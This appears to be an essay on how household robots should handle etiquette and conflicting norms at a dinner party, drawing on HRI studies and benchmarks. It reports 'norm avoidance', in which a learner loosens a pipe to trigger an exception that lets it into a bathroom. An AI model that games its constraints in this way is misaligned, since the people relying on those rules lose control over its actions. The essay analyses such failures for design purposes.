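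A robot should interrupt only when waiting would do more harm. It should interrupt at once if a tea towel is on fire, but it can wait five minutes to ask whether a guest has finished her wine. Most questions can wait too, so the robot can save them up and ask them together when the host is free.

A robot can also interrupt without speaking. Scraping plates beside the host or starting a noisy dishwasher during his punchline draws attention away from him, as talking would. It is also rude to clear some people's plates while others are still eating, because it makes the slow eaters feel they should hurry.

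### Whom to serve first

Serving order sometimes reflects people's needs. A toddler's soup has to cool, and a guest with diabetes who has already taken her insulin shouldn't have to wait. A robot should consider these needs because they are the same whoever is serving.

Serving order can also mark rank, as when the oldest person eats first. If a robot serves a grandmother first, the honour comes from the family that told it to. It should therefore follow a ranking only if the household has asked for one, and otherwise go round the table. Oxford dons follow a similar rule when they pass the port to the left, so nobody has to decide who is most important.

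To serve the oldest guest first without instructions, a robot would have to guess ages from faces, and someone might be offended at being served first. The same problem arises with tone of voice. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* gives the example of a hospitality robot that can come across as friendly and polite to an elderly guest, or as funny and exciting to a child. A host can adapt his tone to his mother because he knows her. If a robot classified a guest of 68 as elderly and started speaking slowly to be polite, it would insult the guest.

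### What not to mention

Tact often means not mentioning things. People pretend not to notice when a guest spills gravy on her sleeve or refills her glass for the fifth time, because mentioning it would embarrass her. She would be just as embarrassed if a robot mentioned it, and the robot has more reason than people do to be tactful, because it may know exactly how many glasses she has had.

Tact mostly requires a robot to stay silent. It can wipe up spilled gravy without comment and refuse to tell the host how much anyone drank. People also tell small lies out of tact, but a robot rarely needs to. If the host asks whether everybody liked the fish, and the robot saw a guest hide hers under the lettuce, it can suggest asking the guests.

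Tact is not a good reason to withhold information that someone needs. If the serving spoon has been in the beef, the robot should tell a vegetarian guest, but it can do so quietly.

### Polite but unclear

The best-known explanation of why people often make requests indirectly comes from Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's book *Politeness* (1987). Its central idea is "face", the positive self-image that people maintain for themselves and one another. In *We Don't Ask Such Things*, Mott, Smith and colleagues describe positive face as the desire to be respected and valued, and negative face as the desire to be free of impositions. Criticism mainly threatens positive face, while requests mainly threaten negative face.

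Brown and Levinson estimate the weight of a threat, W, by adding three things:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between the speaker and the hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how big an imposition the act is in their culture. Suppose each is scored from 1 to 5. Asking a close friend for the bread might score 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, while asking a new boss to move her car might score 4 + 4 + 3 = 11. These scores are only illustrative, but they show why a person might say "bread, please" to the friend and apologise at length to the boss.

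The theory describes four main ways to make a request. A robot that wanted a guest's empty glass could use any of them:

1. Bald on record, which is plain and direct: "Give me your glass."
2. Positive politeness, which appeals to closeness: "We're a good team, you and I. Let's get that glass out of your way."
3. Negative politeness, which acknowledges the imposition: "Sorry to trouble you. May I take your glass?"
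4. Off record, which only hints: "There's still room in the dishwasher."

According to the theory, people move down this list as the threat increases, and say nothing if it is serious enough. A hint is polite because the guest can ignore it without refusing and the speaker can deny having asked for anything, but this also makes it unclear. If the guest keeps her glass, the robot can't tell whether she has declined or taken its remark about the dishwasher as small talk.

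Some indirect requests are clear. "May I take your glass?" is literally a question about permission, but people understand it as a request for the glass. So a robot can be both polite and clear if it uses familiar phrases like this instead of hints.

The robot still has to interpret other people's hints. If the host says that the table is getting crowded, he may want the robot to clear it or may only be remarking on the number of dishes. The robot could take away the empty serving bowls, which it can easily bring back, and ask before removing anything else.

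### Is a robot's "sorry" a lie?

If Earp and colleagues are right that AI systems are not sentient, a robot that says "sorry to trouble you" isn't sorry. One might object that its courtesy is a small lie repeated to everyone it meets. Mott and colleagues cite work suggesting that people can find robots deceptive or disingenuous when the robots' social behaviour is too human.

The usual reply is that people don't always mean their polite phrases either. A receptionist who says "have a nice day" two hundred times a day can't be hoping for it each time. Kant argued similarly in his *Anthropology* (1798) that polite shows of affection and respect don't deceive anyone, because everybody knows how to take them.

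That reply works for some phrases but not others. "Excuse me" gives a warning and "please" marks a request, even if the speaker feels nothing. But "I was worried about you" is a claim about the speaker's feelings, and the listener may rely on it when deciding whom to trust. "Sorry" is somewhere in between. When a person says it, we expect him to put things right and take more care, whatever he feels. A robot that has dropped a plate can reasonably say it too, as long as it then sweeps up the pieces and carries fewer plates next time.

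Manipulation is a more serious worry. A company may make its robot friendly to keep customers paying, and the fact that human courtesy is formulaic doesn't answer that concern. Kant's argument assumes that listeners discount polite phrases, but they may not do so with machines. *Politeness in Human–Robot Interaction* describes media equation theory, which holds that people treat machines much as they treat other people. It also mentions research in which people tended to be polite to computers, though presumably most of them knew that computers have no feelings.

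A reasonable test is whether a phrase would still work if the listener knew exactly why the robot used it. "Behind you" easily passes this test, but "I'd be so sad if you cancelled my subscription" fails it.

People's expectations may change as robots improve. In interviews for *Should robots be polite?*, 11 participants thought a robot's politeness depended on how advanced its technology was. One couldn't yet imagine having a deep conversation with a robot but thought it might be possible in a few years. If robots become much better at conversation, more people may take their warm phrases as sincere, which would strengthen the objection.

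### A question that sounds like a yes

A robot may also receive requests that it ought to refuse. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots May Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, described how ordinary dialogue software can mishandle them. When a request is ambiguous, the software may ask what the speaker means before checking whether the request is acceptable.

Suppose somebody at our dinner tells the robot to drop the guest's phone in the sink, and there are two phones on the table. If the robot asks "The black one or the white one?", it seems willing to obey, even if it would have refused after hearing the answer. In their experiment, Jackson and Williams found that clarifying questions like this misled people about what the robot was prepared to do and weakened people's sense that the relevant norm applied in that situation.

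The second result is more worrying, but it concerns judgments about the situation at hand and doesn't show that people go on to treat phones, or one another, any worse. The problem is also easy to fix. Before asking for clarification, the software can check every plausible meaning of a request. If all of them are unacceptable, the robot can say "I won't put anyone's phone in the sink" without asking which phone. Wen, Jackson and colleagues add that a robot that wrongly suggests it is willing to break moral norms may also lose people's trust and esteem.

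### Rules and roles

When a robot refuses a request, it usually has to give a reason. Tom Williams told Mines Newsroom that by default it would call the act wrong or forbidden. It could instead appeal to a relationship. In *Comparing Norm-Based and Role-Based Strategies for Robot Communication of Role-Grounded Moral Norms*, Wen, Kim and colleagues give the example of a student who asks a classmate for help with cheating. The classmate could reply that cheating is wrong, or that a good classmate wouldn't help. The second reply draws on Confucian role ethics, in which people become virtuous by fulfilling their social roles well. In *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend*, Wen, Han and Williams argue that robots should be able to draw on both norm-based and role-based ethics.

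Wen, Kim and colleagues compared the two approaches in four online experiments, with 316 people in total. A small humanoid robot, NAO, appeared on video and asked participants to count the words "a", "an" and "the" in an old text about hatters, and later in one about coopers. Between the two texts, the robot did one of three things:

- It thanked the participants and told them to continue.
- It thanked them and added that they were obligated to provide high-quality data if they accepted payment.
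- It thanked them and added that a good paid research participant helps researchers by providing high-quality data.

A questionnaire measured people's attitudes to doing paid work well. The experiments differed in when participants filled it in.

| Experiment | Participants | Questionnaire at the start? | After the robot's message | Clear effect of the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | Yes | Questionnaire, then second text | None |
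| 2 | 48 | Yes | Second text, then questionnaire | Appeal to role improved attitudes |
| 3 | 108 | No | Second text, then questionnaire | None |
| 4 | 105 | No | Questionnaire, then second text | Appeal to role reduced errors |

The researchers expected the appeal to obligation to work better in such a short encounter, but it never did. The appeal to people's role did better in two of the 16 overall comparisons, those for errors and attitudes. The evidence for errors was strong, with the results about 15 times as likely if the message mattered as if it didn't. The results for attitudes were only about 3 times as likely, which barely reaches the researchers' minimum for claiming an effect. Eight of the other comparisons gave evidence against any effect, and six were inconclusive.

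Wen and colleagues suggest that an appeal to someone's role works when that person has a chance to reflect or act on it. This is plausible for the fourth experiment, because the questionnaire repeated the phrase "a job I am paid to do", in wording much like the robot's reminder. But they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and the same sequence produced no clear improvement in the first experiment. They think the earlier questionnaire may already have prompted people to reflect, and they acknowledge that some of the findings could be false positives. It would be unwise to design a robot around these findings.

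An appeal to roles could also go badly at a dinner. If a robot tells a visitor that a good guest takes off her shoes, it implies that she is a bad guest. The participants, by contrast, had agreed to do a job for pay, and the robot reminded them of it.

### How blunt should a refusal be?

*Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality* (2022) cites an experiment by Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in which people thought less of a robot if the harshness of its response didn't match the seriousness of the violation. Politeness theory suggests that a robot could hint at small offences and speak plainly about serious ones.

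Mott and colleagues tested this with 31 students at an engineering university and repeated the experiment online with 200 people, most of them white and North American. In the story, Sam and Riley are building circuits with the help of a robot, which also keeps their score and gives out codes for their pay. When Sam goes to the bathroom, Riley asks the robot to do one of four improper things: tamper with the pay codes, help with cheating, join in bullying Sam or play a prank. The robot responds in one of the four styles from politeness theory. Each online participant watched four videos of about ten seconds each, and saw every request and every style once.

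Participants rated the responses on scales from 1 to 7. For harshness, 7 means extremely harsh. For fit, 4 means the response was about as harsh as the request deserved, and lower numbers mean it was too polite.

| Style of response | Harshness | Fit | Likely to be effective | Appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bald on record | 3.83 | 3.75 | 5.17 | 5.76 |
| Positive politeness | 3.18 | 3.39 | 4.63 | 5.24 |
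| Negative politeness | 2.25 | 2.90 | 5.13 | 6.14 |
| Off record | 3.13 | 3.35 | 4.05 | 5.14 |

People preferred the two direct styles. They rated the formal, apologetic response the most appropriate, even though it was also the one most clearly too polite for the request. Hints ranked last for both effectiveness and appropriateness. The four styles got similar ratings for naturalness, so hints didn't rank last because they sounded odd. One participant complained that the robot sometimes didn't even give a yes or no, which is what politeness theory would predict of a hint.

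Mott and colleagues conclude that robots should match their harshness to the offence but use only direct language, a policy they call "bounded proportionality". The evidence for direct language is much stronger than the evidence for matching. In the larger experiment, the style that people thought most effective didn't depend on what Riley had asked for, and the evidence on appropriateness was inconclusive. So a robot might do nearly as well with one formal refusal for every such request. The experiment also measured only what viewers guessed would be effective, so it doesn't show whether a real person would stop asking.

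Participants could also write what else they would want to know about the situation. About 20 asked about the data the robot collected or who would see it, including whether it would report Riley. Sixteen were concerned about the robot's power over the workers, and 17 about its ability to enforce its designers' norms. These concerns seem reasonable, because a robot that tells Riley off may have a camera and a manager's support, while a colleague would only be giving her own opinion.

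A robot in a home represents its host. If its courtesy can express the host's respect for a guest, its rebukes can express his disapproval, whether or not he feels any. That is a good reason for the robot not to correct a guest's table manners. It should refuse improper requests and speak up when someone else is about to be harmed, for instance when a child is about to eat salad cut with a knife used on raw chicken. One plain sentence is enough, said quietly if possible.

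### Should people have to say "please"?

As far as anyone knows, rudeness doesn't hurt a robot, so any reason to be polite to it must come from the effects on people. The usual worry is that giving curt orders to machines will make people, especially children, curt with one another.

There isn't much evidence that the way people treat digital assistants affects how they treat other people. Burton and Gaskin (2019), in *"Thank You, Siri"*, studied 274 students and found no sign of such an effect. But the students learned their manners long before they owned such a device, and a survey could easily miss a slow change.

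Children may be more susceptible. In *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* (2021), Hiniker and colleagues had an animated character on a tablet teach 22 children to say "bungo" whenever it spoke too slowly. Most later tried the word on a parent who was speaking slowly, but few tried it on a researcher. So children can carry a habit from a machine to a person, but they seem to consider who the person is. Since "bungo" is a funny made-up word that children might enjoy trying out on their parents, the experiment doesn't show that a rude tone would spread too.

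In 2018, Amazon and Google introduced features that let their voice assistants respond warmly when children say "please". It seems sensible for robots to go no further than this. Parents who want help teaching manners can turn such a feature on, and a child who forgets the word still gets an answer. Guests may find it unpleasant if a host barks at his robot all evening, but they can tell him so themselves.

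A robot that would not act until someone said "please" would be much worse. It would be hard on people who stammer or are still learning the language, and it could be dangerous in an emergency. Someone whose sleeve is caught in the gripper will shout "stop", and the robot has to obey immediately.

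## Which norm applies in which room and company, and which gives way in a conflict?

A robot could store every rule of a house and still apply one at the wrong moment. In *A Formal Theory of Norms*, Olson (2025) gives the example of a weather report from Google Assistant, which is useful while Olson is getting dressed. But the assistant doesn't recognize that it shouldn't give one while Olson is asleep. Sometimes two rules apply and the robot can't follow both. So a robot needs norm activation, the process by which features of a situation make particular norms relevant, and a way to decide which norm gives way.

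### How a place brings norms to mind

When a phone rings in a library, its owner may whisper "hold on" and take the call outside. Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017) use this example in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* to show that a situation can activate several norms at once. People should answer when someone calls, mustn't talk on the phone in a library, and may whisper briefly, and the owner's response respects all three norms.

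In *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2017) propose that people store norms in an organised system, that each context activates part of it, and that people keep updating it. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) suggest that the system might be a network in which each point is an instruction, such as "be quiet", with a value for how strongly people demand it of one another. The link between two points represents the probability that the same context activates both. Widespread or important norms probably sit at the centre of a context's cluster, with weaker ones around the edge.

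Norms could be activated in two ways. A person or robot might use the room, the hour and who is there to identify the whole situation, such as a dinner party, and then activate all its norms together. Or each feature might activate its own norm, so that someone else's phone activates one about phones and a person making a speech activates one about interrupting. Since such features tend to occur together, this second way could produce the right set of norms without anyone identifying the situation. Malle and colleagues say that nobody yet knows exactly how people activate norms.

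There is better evidence on how specific norms are to particular places. In *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021) showed 119 people pictures of scenes such as a library, a beach and a restaurant. Some participants listed what people are supposed to do there, some what they are allowed to do, and others what they are not allowed to do. Among the ten most common answers for each of eight scenes, 87.5% of the things people were supposed to do came up for only one scene, compared with 48.8% of the prohibitions. Participants also listed fewer prohibitions and agreed about them less.

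The researchers suggest that people think of what to do in a place when they enter it, but think of a prohibition mainly when they consider breaking it. This could cause trouble for a robot, because its planner may produce actions that no person would consider. For example, it might stack dirty plates in a cot because that is the nearest flat surface, and nobody would have thought to list a rule against it.

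Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, recommend using training manuals, interviews and experiments like these to collect a setting's norms before a robot starts work there. People would then correct the actions the robot's software proposes. These corrections seem especially valuable for prohibitions, since they let someone object to the plates in the cot. Homes will probably need more corrections than workplaces. The eight scenes were all public, because the researchers expected people to share norms most widely in public places.

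### One plate in four places

Picking up a plate shows how much can change from one place to another. The details here are invented, but the norms are familiar.

When the plate is by the kitchen sink after a meal, hygiene matters most, so the robot needs to know what has touched the plate and what its gripper touched last. The robot doesn't need anyone's permission, and a little noise is fine.

In the dining room, the same plate is in front of a guest. She has a claim to whatever she hasn't eaten, and the robot should wait to clear the plate until the host has finished his story and the slower eaters have put down their forks.

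A robot clearing a plate from a bedside table has to knock before entering the bedroom, and if nobody answers, someone may be asleep. The plate may hold toast crusts or tomorrow's pills. If a guest is staying the night in the room, the host's instruction to clear up probably doesn't cover the plate.

In a restaurant, clearing plates is the waiter's job, and food-safety law applies to what happens to the plates next. A robot working there can take an empty plate. A robot helping a disabled customer should leave the plate on the table, even if it clears that customer's plates at home every evening. For a similar reason, Malle and colleagues told participants which role to imagine in each picture, since a waiter and a customer in the same restaurant have different things to do.

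A robot that went only by the room would make bad mistakes. At a party where guests stand in the kitchen, a rule that plates in the kitchen go in the dishwasher would make it take food out of people's hands. Reacting to features of the scene would prevent this, because a plate of food in somebody's hand means much the same anywhere. But a single feature can also mislead. Candles in a dark room might mean that the power has failed or that someone is about to carry in a birthday cake, and people would want the robot to turn on the lights only in the first case.

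*A Computational Framework for Norm-Aware Reasoning in Autonomous Systems* (Krishnamoorthy, 2019) uses a decision tree, a series of questions about features of the situation, to select the active norms. The questions can cover who is present, because the same task in the same room may activate different norms for the owner, a guest and a stranger.

### An allergic guest in two countries

People from different countries may also want different things from a robot in the same room, as Li, Milani and colleagues found in *Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures* (2019). They gave 15 scenarios to 301 people in the United States and 435 in mainland China, who rated a household robot's possible actions from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers randomly varied details such as the severity of a danger between participants.

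One scenario is close to our dinner. While the host and guests are talking, the robot works out from their conversation that a guest may be allergic to something in the dish about to be served. Both groups preferred that the robot discreetly tell only its owner, but they disagreed about the alternatives. The table gives average ratings for this and four other scenarios.

| Situation | What the robot does | US | China |
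|---|---|---|---|
| Guest may be allergic to the food | Interrupts and tells everyone | 4.49 | 3.56 |
| | Takes no action because of table manners | 1.66 | 4.21 |
| Fire or burst pipe while the owner is in the bathroom | Goes straight in | 5.35 | 4.56 |
| | Knocks first | 4.32 | 4.79 |
| Someone approaches on the wrong side of the hallway | Stays on the right | 2.65 | 3.34 |
| | Moves aside to accommodate the person | 5.61 | 4.64 |
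| Someone asks about an outfit | Gives an honest opinion | 5.40 | 4.69 |
| | Answers tactfully | 3.94 | 5.14 |
| Payment details are missing from a grocery order | Asks the owner | 5.97 | 5.35 |
| | Looks them up in the purchase history | 3.72 | 4.47 |

The most striking result is for the allergy scenario, where Americans rated interruption far above silence and Chinese respondents rated silence above interruption. Avoiding the ends of the scale could narrow the gap between the Chinese ratings but not reverse their order. Still, the Chinese rating for silence, 4.21, is barely above the midpoint, and the answers varied widely, so there was no consensus among Chinese respondents that the robot should keep quiet. The survey also left out an obvious option, whispering to the guest herself.

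Some of the other differences matter less for a robot's design than they seem to. In the hallway, respondents could also rate moving aside for the person's safety, which is the same movement for a different reason. People in both countries wanted the robot to give way, so it can move aside in both Boston and Beijing. At the bathroom door, Chinese respondents rated going straight in and knocking only 0.23 apart.

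### What might explain the differences

Li and colleagues suggest that the Chinese respondents accepted silence about the allergy because food allergies are less common in Asian countries and people there take them less seriously. If so, the two groups may have agreed that safety comes before table manners but differed on how dangerous the allergy was. Separate results for mild and severe allergies would have helped to test this, but they weren't published.

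They explain other results by distinguishing "tight" cultures, which have strict norms and punish people who break them, from "loose" ones, which tolerate more. China is usually considered tight, which fits the higher Chinese ratings for knocking and keeping to the right. The distinction less clearly explains why Chinese respondents were more willing to let a robot look up payment details without asking.

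They explain the outfit results by saying that people in China care more about how others see them. But Chinese respondents rated honesty above tact when the person in the outfit was a stranger (5.61 to 4.47), and tact above honesty when it was a friend (5.63 to 4.20). A robot that was always tactful in China would therefore often give the wrong response. The relationship made no significant difference to the Americans' answers.

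These results don't show that nationality caused the differences. The American respondents were 40.6 years old on average and the Chinese 30.9, and 63.5% of the Chinese sample were women, compared with about half of the American sample. The reported comparisons between countries don't adjust for age or gender. Both groups were paid to answer online surveys, and they are unlikely to represent people such as retired farmers in either country. The researchers also discarded about a third of the responses in each country, including incomplete and careless ones, and reported only the six scenarios they found most informative. The other nine may show smaller differences.

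Even if the averages are right, people within each country disagreed a lot. Country explained 39% of the variation in ratings of silence about the allergy, but only 3.9% for going straight into the bathroom. If those bathroom ratings followed bell curves, a randomly chosen Chinese respondent would favour going straight in more than a randomly chosen American would in nearly two out of five pairings. Whether there was a fire or a burst pipe explained about 10% of the variation, more than country did, so a robot deciding whether to go in would learn more from checking for smoke than from knowing its owner's nationality.

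A manufacturer could base the initial settings on national averages, but the household should be able to change them easily. The averages don't help a guest with a severe peanut allergy, because the danger is the same in either country.

In Komatsu and colleagues' second experiment, 55.7% of American participants and 44.7% of Japanese participants thought it permissible to sacrifice one miner to save four. Americans also assigned more blame overall, but participants in both countries assigned extra blame to a robot that stood by.

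They had predicted this pattern, reasoning that norms come from a culture's traditions while blame depends on more general ways of thinking about causes and intentions. This is plausible, but the comparison has the same weakness as the one with China. The Japanese participants were students who averaged 21 years old, while the Americans were online workers who averaged 36.7.

### Ranking the norms

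Norms conflict when no available action satisfies every norm that applies. In an example from Krishnamoorthy's thesis, one norm obliges a robot to be in the bathroom and another forbids it to be there. The thesis adopts strict priority, which it calls the most common solution. The robot obeys the highest-ranked norm and violates any lower ones that conflict with it.

A ranking of norms is easy to explain to a family. If safety ranks above manners, a robot can't let somebody get hurt to avoid awkwardness. But a single ranking can't suit every situation. Privacy should outrank the duty to fix a dripping tap, for example, but not a burst pipe that is about to bring down the ceiling.

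### Weighing the norms

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, give each norm a number instead. They simulated a robot vacuum cleaner with the following norms and weights:

- Keep all the rooms clean (1).
- Don't talk to people while they are speaking (5).
- Don't get damaged (200).
- Don't injure people or allow them to be injured (40,000).

At every step, the robot can suspend a norm, which adds a penalty equal to the norm's weight. The software looks for the plan with the lowest expected total penalty, multiplying each penalty by 0.99 for every step it lies in the future.

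In one test, a puddle would damage the robot but will evaporate in three steps. The penalty is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801, or about 2.97, for waiting and 200 for vacuuming, so the robot waits.

In another, there is broken glass on the floor, and the robot can't warn the person in the next room. At each step, she has a 12.5% chance of walking in and getting hurt. Ignoring the glass for one step carries a penalty of at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000, or 5,001. The robot vacuums up the glass instead, which damages the robot and carries a penalty of 200.

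The last test is the closest to our dinner. The robot can now warn the person, but she is on the phone. Reaching her takes one step, and there is an 80% chance she will still be talking, so the expected penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8, or 3.96. The robot would then leave the glass where it is, and the penalty for a floor that stays dirty forever is 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. The total of 103.96 is less than 200, so the robot interrupts her call and never cleans up the glass.

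Interrupting the call seems right, but leaving the glass there forever is strange, and that result depends on how much the robot discounts future violations. If it multiplied penalties by 0.996 at each step instead of 0.99, the total penalty for the dirty floor would be 250 and the robot would vacuum up the glass. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future violations should count for less.

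The method also becomes slow as the number of norms grows, because each norm can be kept or suspended. Four norms give 16 combinations, but 20 give more than a million. Krishnamoorthy's planner reduces the number by including only the norms that are active in the current context, so if five of the 20 are active, there are 32 combinations.

### The allergy case in numbers

Ranking and weighing can lead to different actions at the same dinner. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the robot estimates that the guest has a 10% chance of an allergic reaction if it does nothing. The chance falls to 0.3% if it quietly tells the host, who might not reach her in time, and to 0.1% if it announces the allergy to the whole table.

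Interrupting the host carries a penalty of 5, and embarrassing the guest in front of everyone adds 50. A severe reaction carries a penalty of 10,000 and a mild one 20. The expected penalty for each action is its penalty for bad manners plus the chance of a reaction multiplied by that reaction's penalty.

| Action | Chance of a reaction | Cost in manners | Total if severe | Total if mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
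| Tell the whole table | 0.1% | 55 | 65 | 55.02 |
| Tell the host quietly | 0.3% | 5 | 35 | 5.06 |
| Do nothing | 10% | 0 | 1,000 | 2 |

Suppose strict priority puts the guest's safety first and requires the robot to minimise the risk to her. The robot then tells the whole table, whether the allergy is severe or mild, because this makes the risk 0.1% rather than 0.3%. If the robot weights the norms instead, it tells the host quietly when the allergy is severe and does nothing when it is mild.

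The two methods agree when there is less time. If the guest is already lifting her fork, telling the host might leave the guest with a 5% chance of a severe reaction, for a total penalty of 505, so both methods have the robot speak up at once. With these weights, an announcement is worth the embarrassment whenever it lowers the chance of a severe reaction by more than half a percentage point compared with telling the host.

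Both methods give at least one answer that seems wrong. Under strict priority, the robot humiliates the guest to reduce a risk only slightly. Under weighing, it lets her find out about a mild allergy when her mouth starts to itch, because the calculation leaves out her claim to know what she is eating. Weighing can also let many small harms outweigh a serious one. Suppose the robot could warn her only by making an announcement, which would cause embarrassment worth 50 for each guest at the table. With 20 guests, the announcement's total harm would be 1,015, so the robot would stay silent about a severe allergy.

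A limit on acceptable risk works better here. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes such a limit, taken from an earlier design by Neufeld. The software rejects every action with more expected violations than a set limit, then picks the remaining action that is best for the task. If every action exceeds the limit, it chooses among those with the fewest expected violations.

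At our dinner, the robot could reject any action that leaves more than a 0.5% chance of a reaction, then pick the most polite of the rest. It would tell the host quietly in both the severe and the mild case. But somebody has to set the limit, and at 0.2% the robot would go back to making an announcement. Alcaraz calls the choice of such limits arbitrary.

### Exceptions and exceptions to exceptions

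People at a dinner table are more likely to state a default rule with an exception, such as that nobody should interrupt the host unless there is an emergency, than to calculate which norm matters more. A robot following such a rule has to find out whether the exception applies.

Alcaraz represents such reasoning as a set of arguments that can defeat one another. Applied to our dinner, it might go like this:

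1. The default rule is that the robot shouldn't interrupt the host.
2. A guest is about to eat something that could make her ill, which defeats the rule.
3. The host has already given her a separate dish without peanuts, which defeats the second argument.

If only the first two arguments apply, the robot may interrupt. If the third also applies, it defeats the second, and the default rule applies again. A family can check this reasoning more easily than a sum with weights of 50 and 10,000, and can correct it by adding another exception.

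In the thesis's design, one part of the software learns a task by trial and error, while another, the adviser, determines which norms apply and whether the learner has violated them. The adviser is adapted from Jiminy, an earlier system that represents the views of several stakeholders, such as the family, the manufacturer and the law in a smart home. Jiminy first checks whether the stakeholders' arguments already settle the matter. If they don't, it combines their norms, and if that also fails, it applies a rule about whose view takes precedence.

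An exception also differs from a justified violation. If the rule is to knock unless the house is on fire, a robot that bursts in during a fire hasn't broken the rule. On the weighing approach, it has violated a norm for a good enough reason. The weighing approach seems to describe the interrupted story better, because the host has still lost his punchline and the robot ought to apologise.

Exceptions create a risk that Alcaraz calls norm avoidance, in which software learns to get around a norm instead of following it. Suppose a robot's training rewards it for a clean bathroom, but it may enter an occupied one only if a pipe has burst. It might learn to loosen a pipe so that it can enter. Designers can reduce this risk by disallowing exceptions that the robot brought about. Alcaraz tested the main design on a simulated taxi, which is much simpler than a household with guests.

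### When asking helps

A robot that can't settle a conflict between norms can often ask someone. In *Extended Norms*, Arnold and Scheutz (2022) doubt that either learning people's preferences by observation or programming explicit norms will be enough for real interactions between people and robots. In the grocery scenario, both groups preferred the robot to ask for payment details rather than look them up, which suggests that people are willing to answer questions.

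A robot can break a norm just by asking a question. Asking a guest across the table whether she is allergic to peanuts embarrasses her as much as announcing her allergy would. If the robot knocks on a bedroom door to ask whether it may vacuum, it wakes the person sleeping inside. The robot should ask only if there is time, the person it asks is entitled to decide, and the question would do less harm than a wrong guess.

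In most conflicts at a dinner table, the robot has time to put the serving dish down in the kitchen, wait for a pause and then speak to the host. Delaying the food by a minute breaks no norm that anyone cares much about, and it may remove the conflict.

### Going through the bathroom door

An emergency may leave no time to ask. Knocking and waiting protects the privacy of the person in the bathroom, but if the house is on fire, the delay could kill her. Hardly anyone would insist on privacy then, and the robot would be intruding on the same person it is trying to help. The decision is harder when the robot must intrude on one person to help another, as when it has to go through a guest's bedroom to stop a leak that is ruining the flat below.

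A robot that has to break a norm can often still follow part of it. In a fire, it can bang on the bathroom door, shout "fire" and go in a few seconds later, as a person would. Li and colleagues had respondents rate knocking and barging in separately, so the ratings don't show how many people would most like the robot to do both.

The order of actions also matters. In one of Krishnamoorthy's simulated scenarios, a fire starts on the stove just as a child comes into the kitchen, and the robot has to decide whether to put out the fire or move the child to safety first. A robot normally shouldn't pick up a child who hasn't asked, but a burning stove justifies it. If the flames are small and a lid is within reach, putting out the fire may protect the child sooner.

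People may judge a robot harshly if it holds back. Komatsu and colleagues found that participants who had said it was permissible to intervene, and then learned that the repairman or robot had done nothing, gave the robot just under 17 points more blame than the man. This was true in both Japan and the United States. A choice between four miners and one is very different from a choice between a fire and someone's privacy, so the number doesn't carry over. But people probably wouldn't accept good manners as an excuse if a robot had waited outside the door during a fire.

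But a robot that intervenes too easily is a nuisance. If it mistakes steam from the shower for smoke every week, the residents will switch it off, and it will be no help in a real fire. It should use the few seconds available to check for heat or a second alarm. Afterwards, it should tell the person why it came in, so she can correct it if it was wrong.

### Refusing the host

Telling the host quietly about the guest's allergy works only if he acts on it. Suppose he whispers back, "It's just a bit of peanut, don't make a fuss." He can waive the norm against interrupting his story, because it protects him, but as with the salad knife, he can't accept a risk on the guest's behalf. The robot should refuse to serve her the dish and quietly tell her it contains peanut. If she is about to take a bite, it should say so out loud.

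A robot can refuse an order on weaker evidence than it would need to interfere with what its owner is doing. If it won't carry the plate, the host can carry it himself, so a mistaken refusal does little harm. Snatching the plate from his hands would be a serious mistake if the robot had misheard the conversation. Warning the guest also needs little evidence, because if the warning is wrong she can just say that she isn't allergic.

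An order to stop is different from an order to serve peanuts. The robot should obey it even if it seems pointless, because a robot that has stopped can rarely hurt anyone. There are a few exceptions. For example, a robot carrying a child out of a burning kitchen should get her to safety before it stops.

Another of Li and colleagues' scenarios shows that loyalty makes refusal harder. A household robot witnesses an accident for which its owner may be responsible, and someone investigating wants evidence. Across both countries, people preferred that the robot provide it only if its owner said so (5.40). Always telling the truth came second (4.71), and providing evidence only when it helped the owner came last (3.95).

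But the survey asked people to imagine they owned the robot, and the person hurt in the accident might have answered differently. Americans rated truthfulness at 4.70 when the owner in the story wasn't responsible and at 3.99 when he was. The difference looks more like self-interest than a considered view about robots.

The three options also don't distinguish silence from deception. A household robot sees much of people's private lives, so there is a good case for not letting it hand over recordings to anyone who asks. If the owner tells it to keep quiet, it can refer the investigator to him, and the law can determine whether he has to provide the recording. If he tells it to delete the recording or say it saw nothing, it should refuse.

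## Can current robots tell which norm applies?

If asked whether to wash a knife that has cut raw chicken before slicing bread with it, a current language model will almost certainly answer yes. But a planner built on the same model might not wash the knife when the host asks only for sliced bread. It might not recognize that this knife cut the chicken, or it might be unable to fit the washing into its plan. So a robot can break a norm even if its language model answers questions about that norm correctly.

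Several research groups published tests of these abilities in 2026, nearly all in simulation. The scores range from 0% to almost 100%, and they are hard to interpret without knowing what each one measures.

### Putting the mop back

Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) built 550 simulated scenes for *NormAct*, 50 for each of 11 everyday tasks. In each scene, the planner receives a first-person picture, a second picture with the objects numbered, an ordinary goal, and a list of actions such as picking something up, knocking on a door or speaking to someone. It can reach the goal with or without breaking a norm. The evaluation covers only the actions the planner chooses, so a polite explanation does not improve its result.

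GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each attempted every scene under three conditions: with only the goal, with the goal and a broad reminder such as "Please follow traffic rules", and with the specific rule.

Given only the goal, the planners reached it in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in 24.7%. Most often, in 779 of 1,650 trials, they reached the goal and broke the norm. The broad reminder raised compliance to 43.9%, and the specific rule to 63.8%. The table shows how often planners followed the norm in the four tasks closest to clearing up after dinner.

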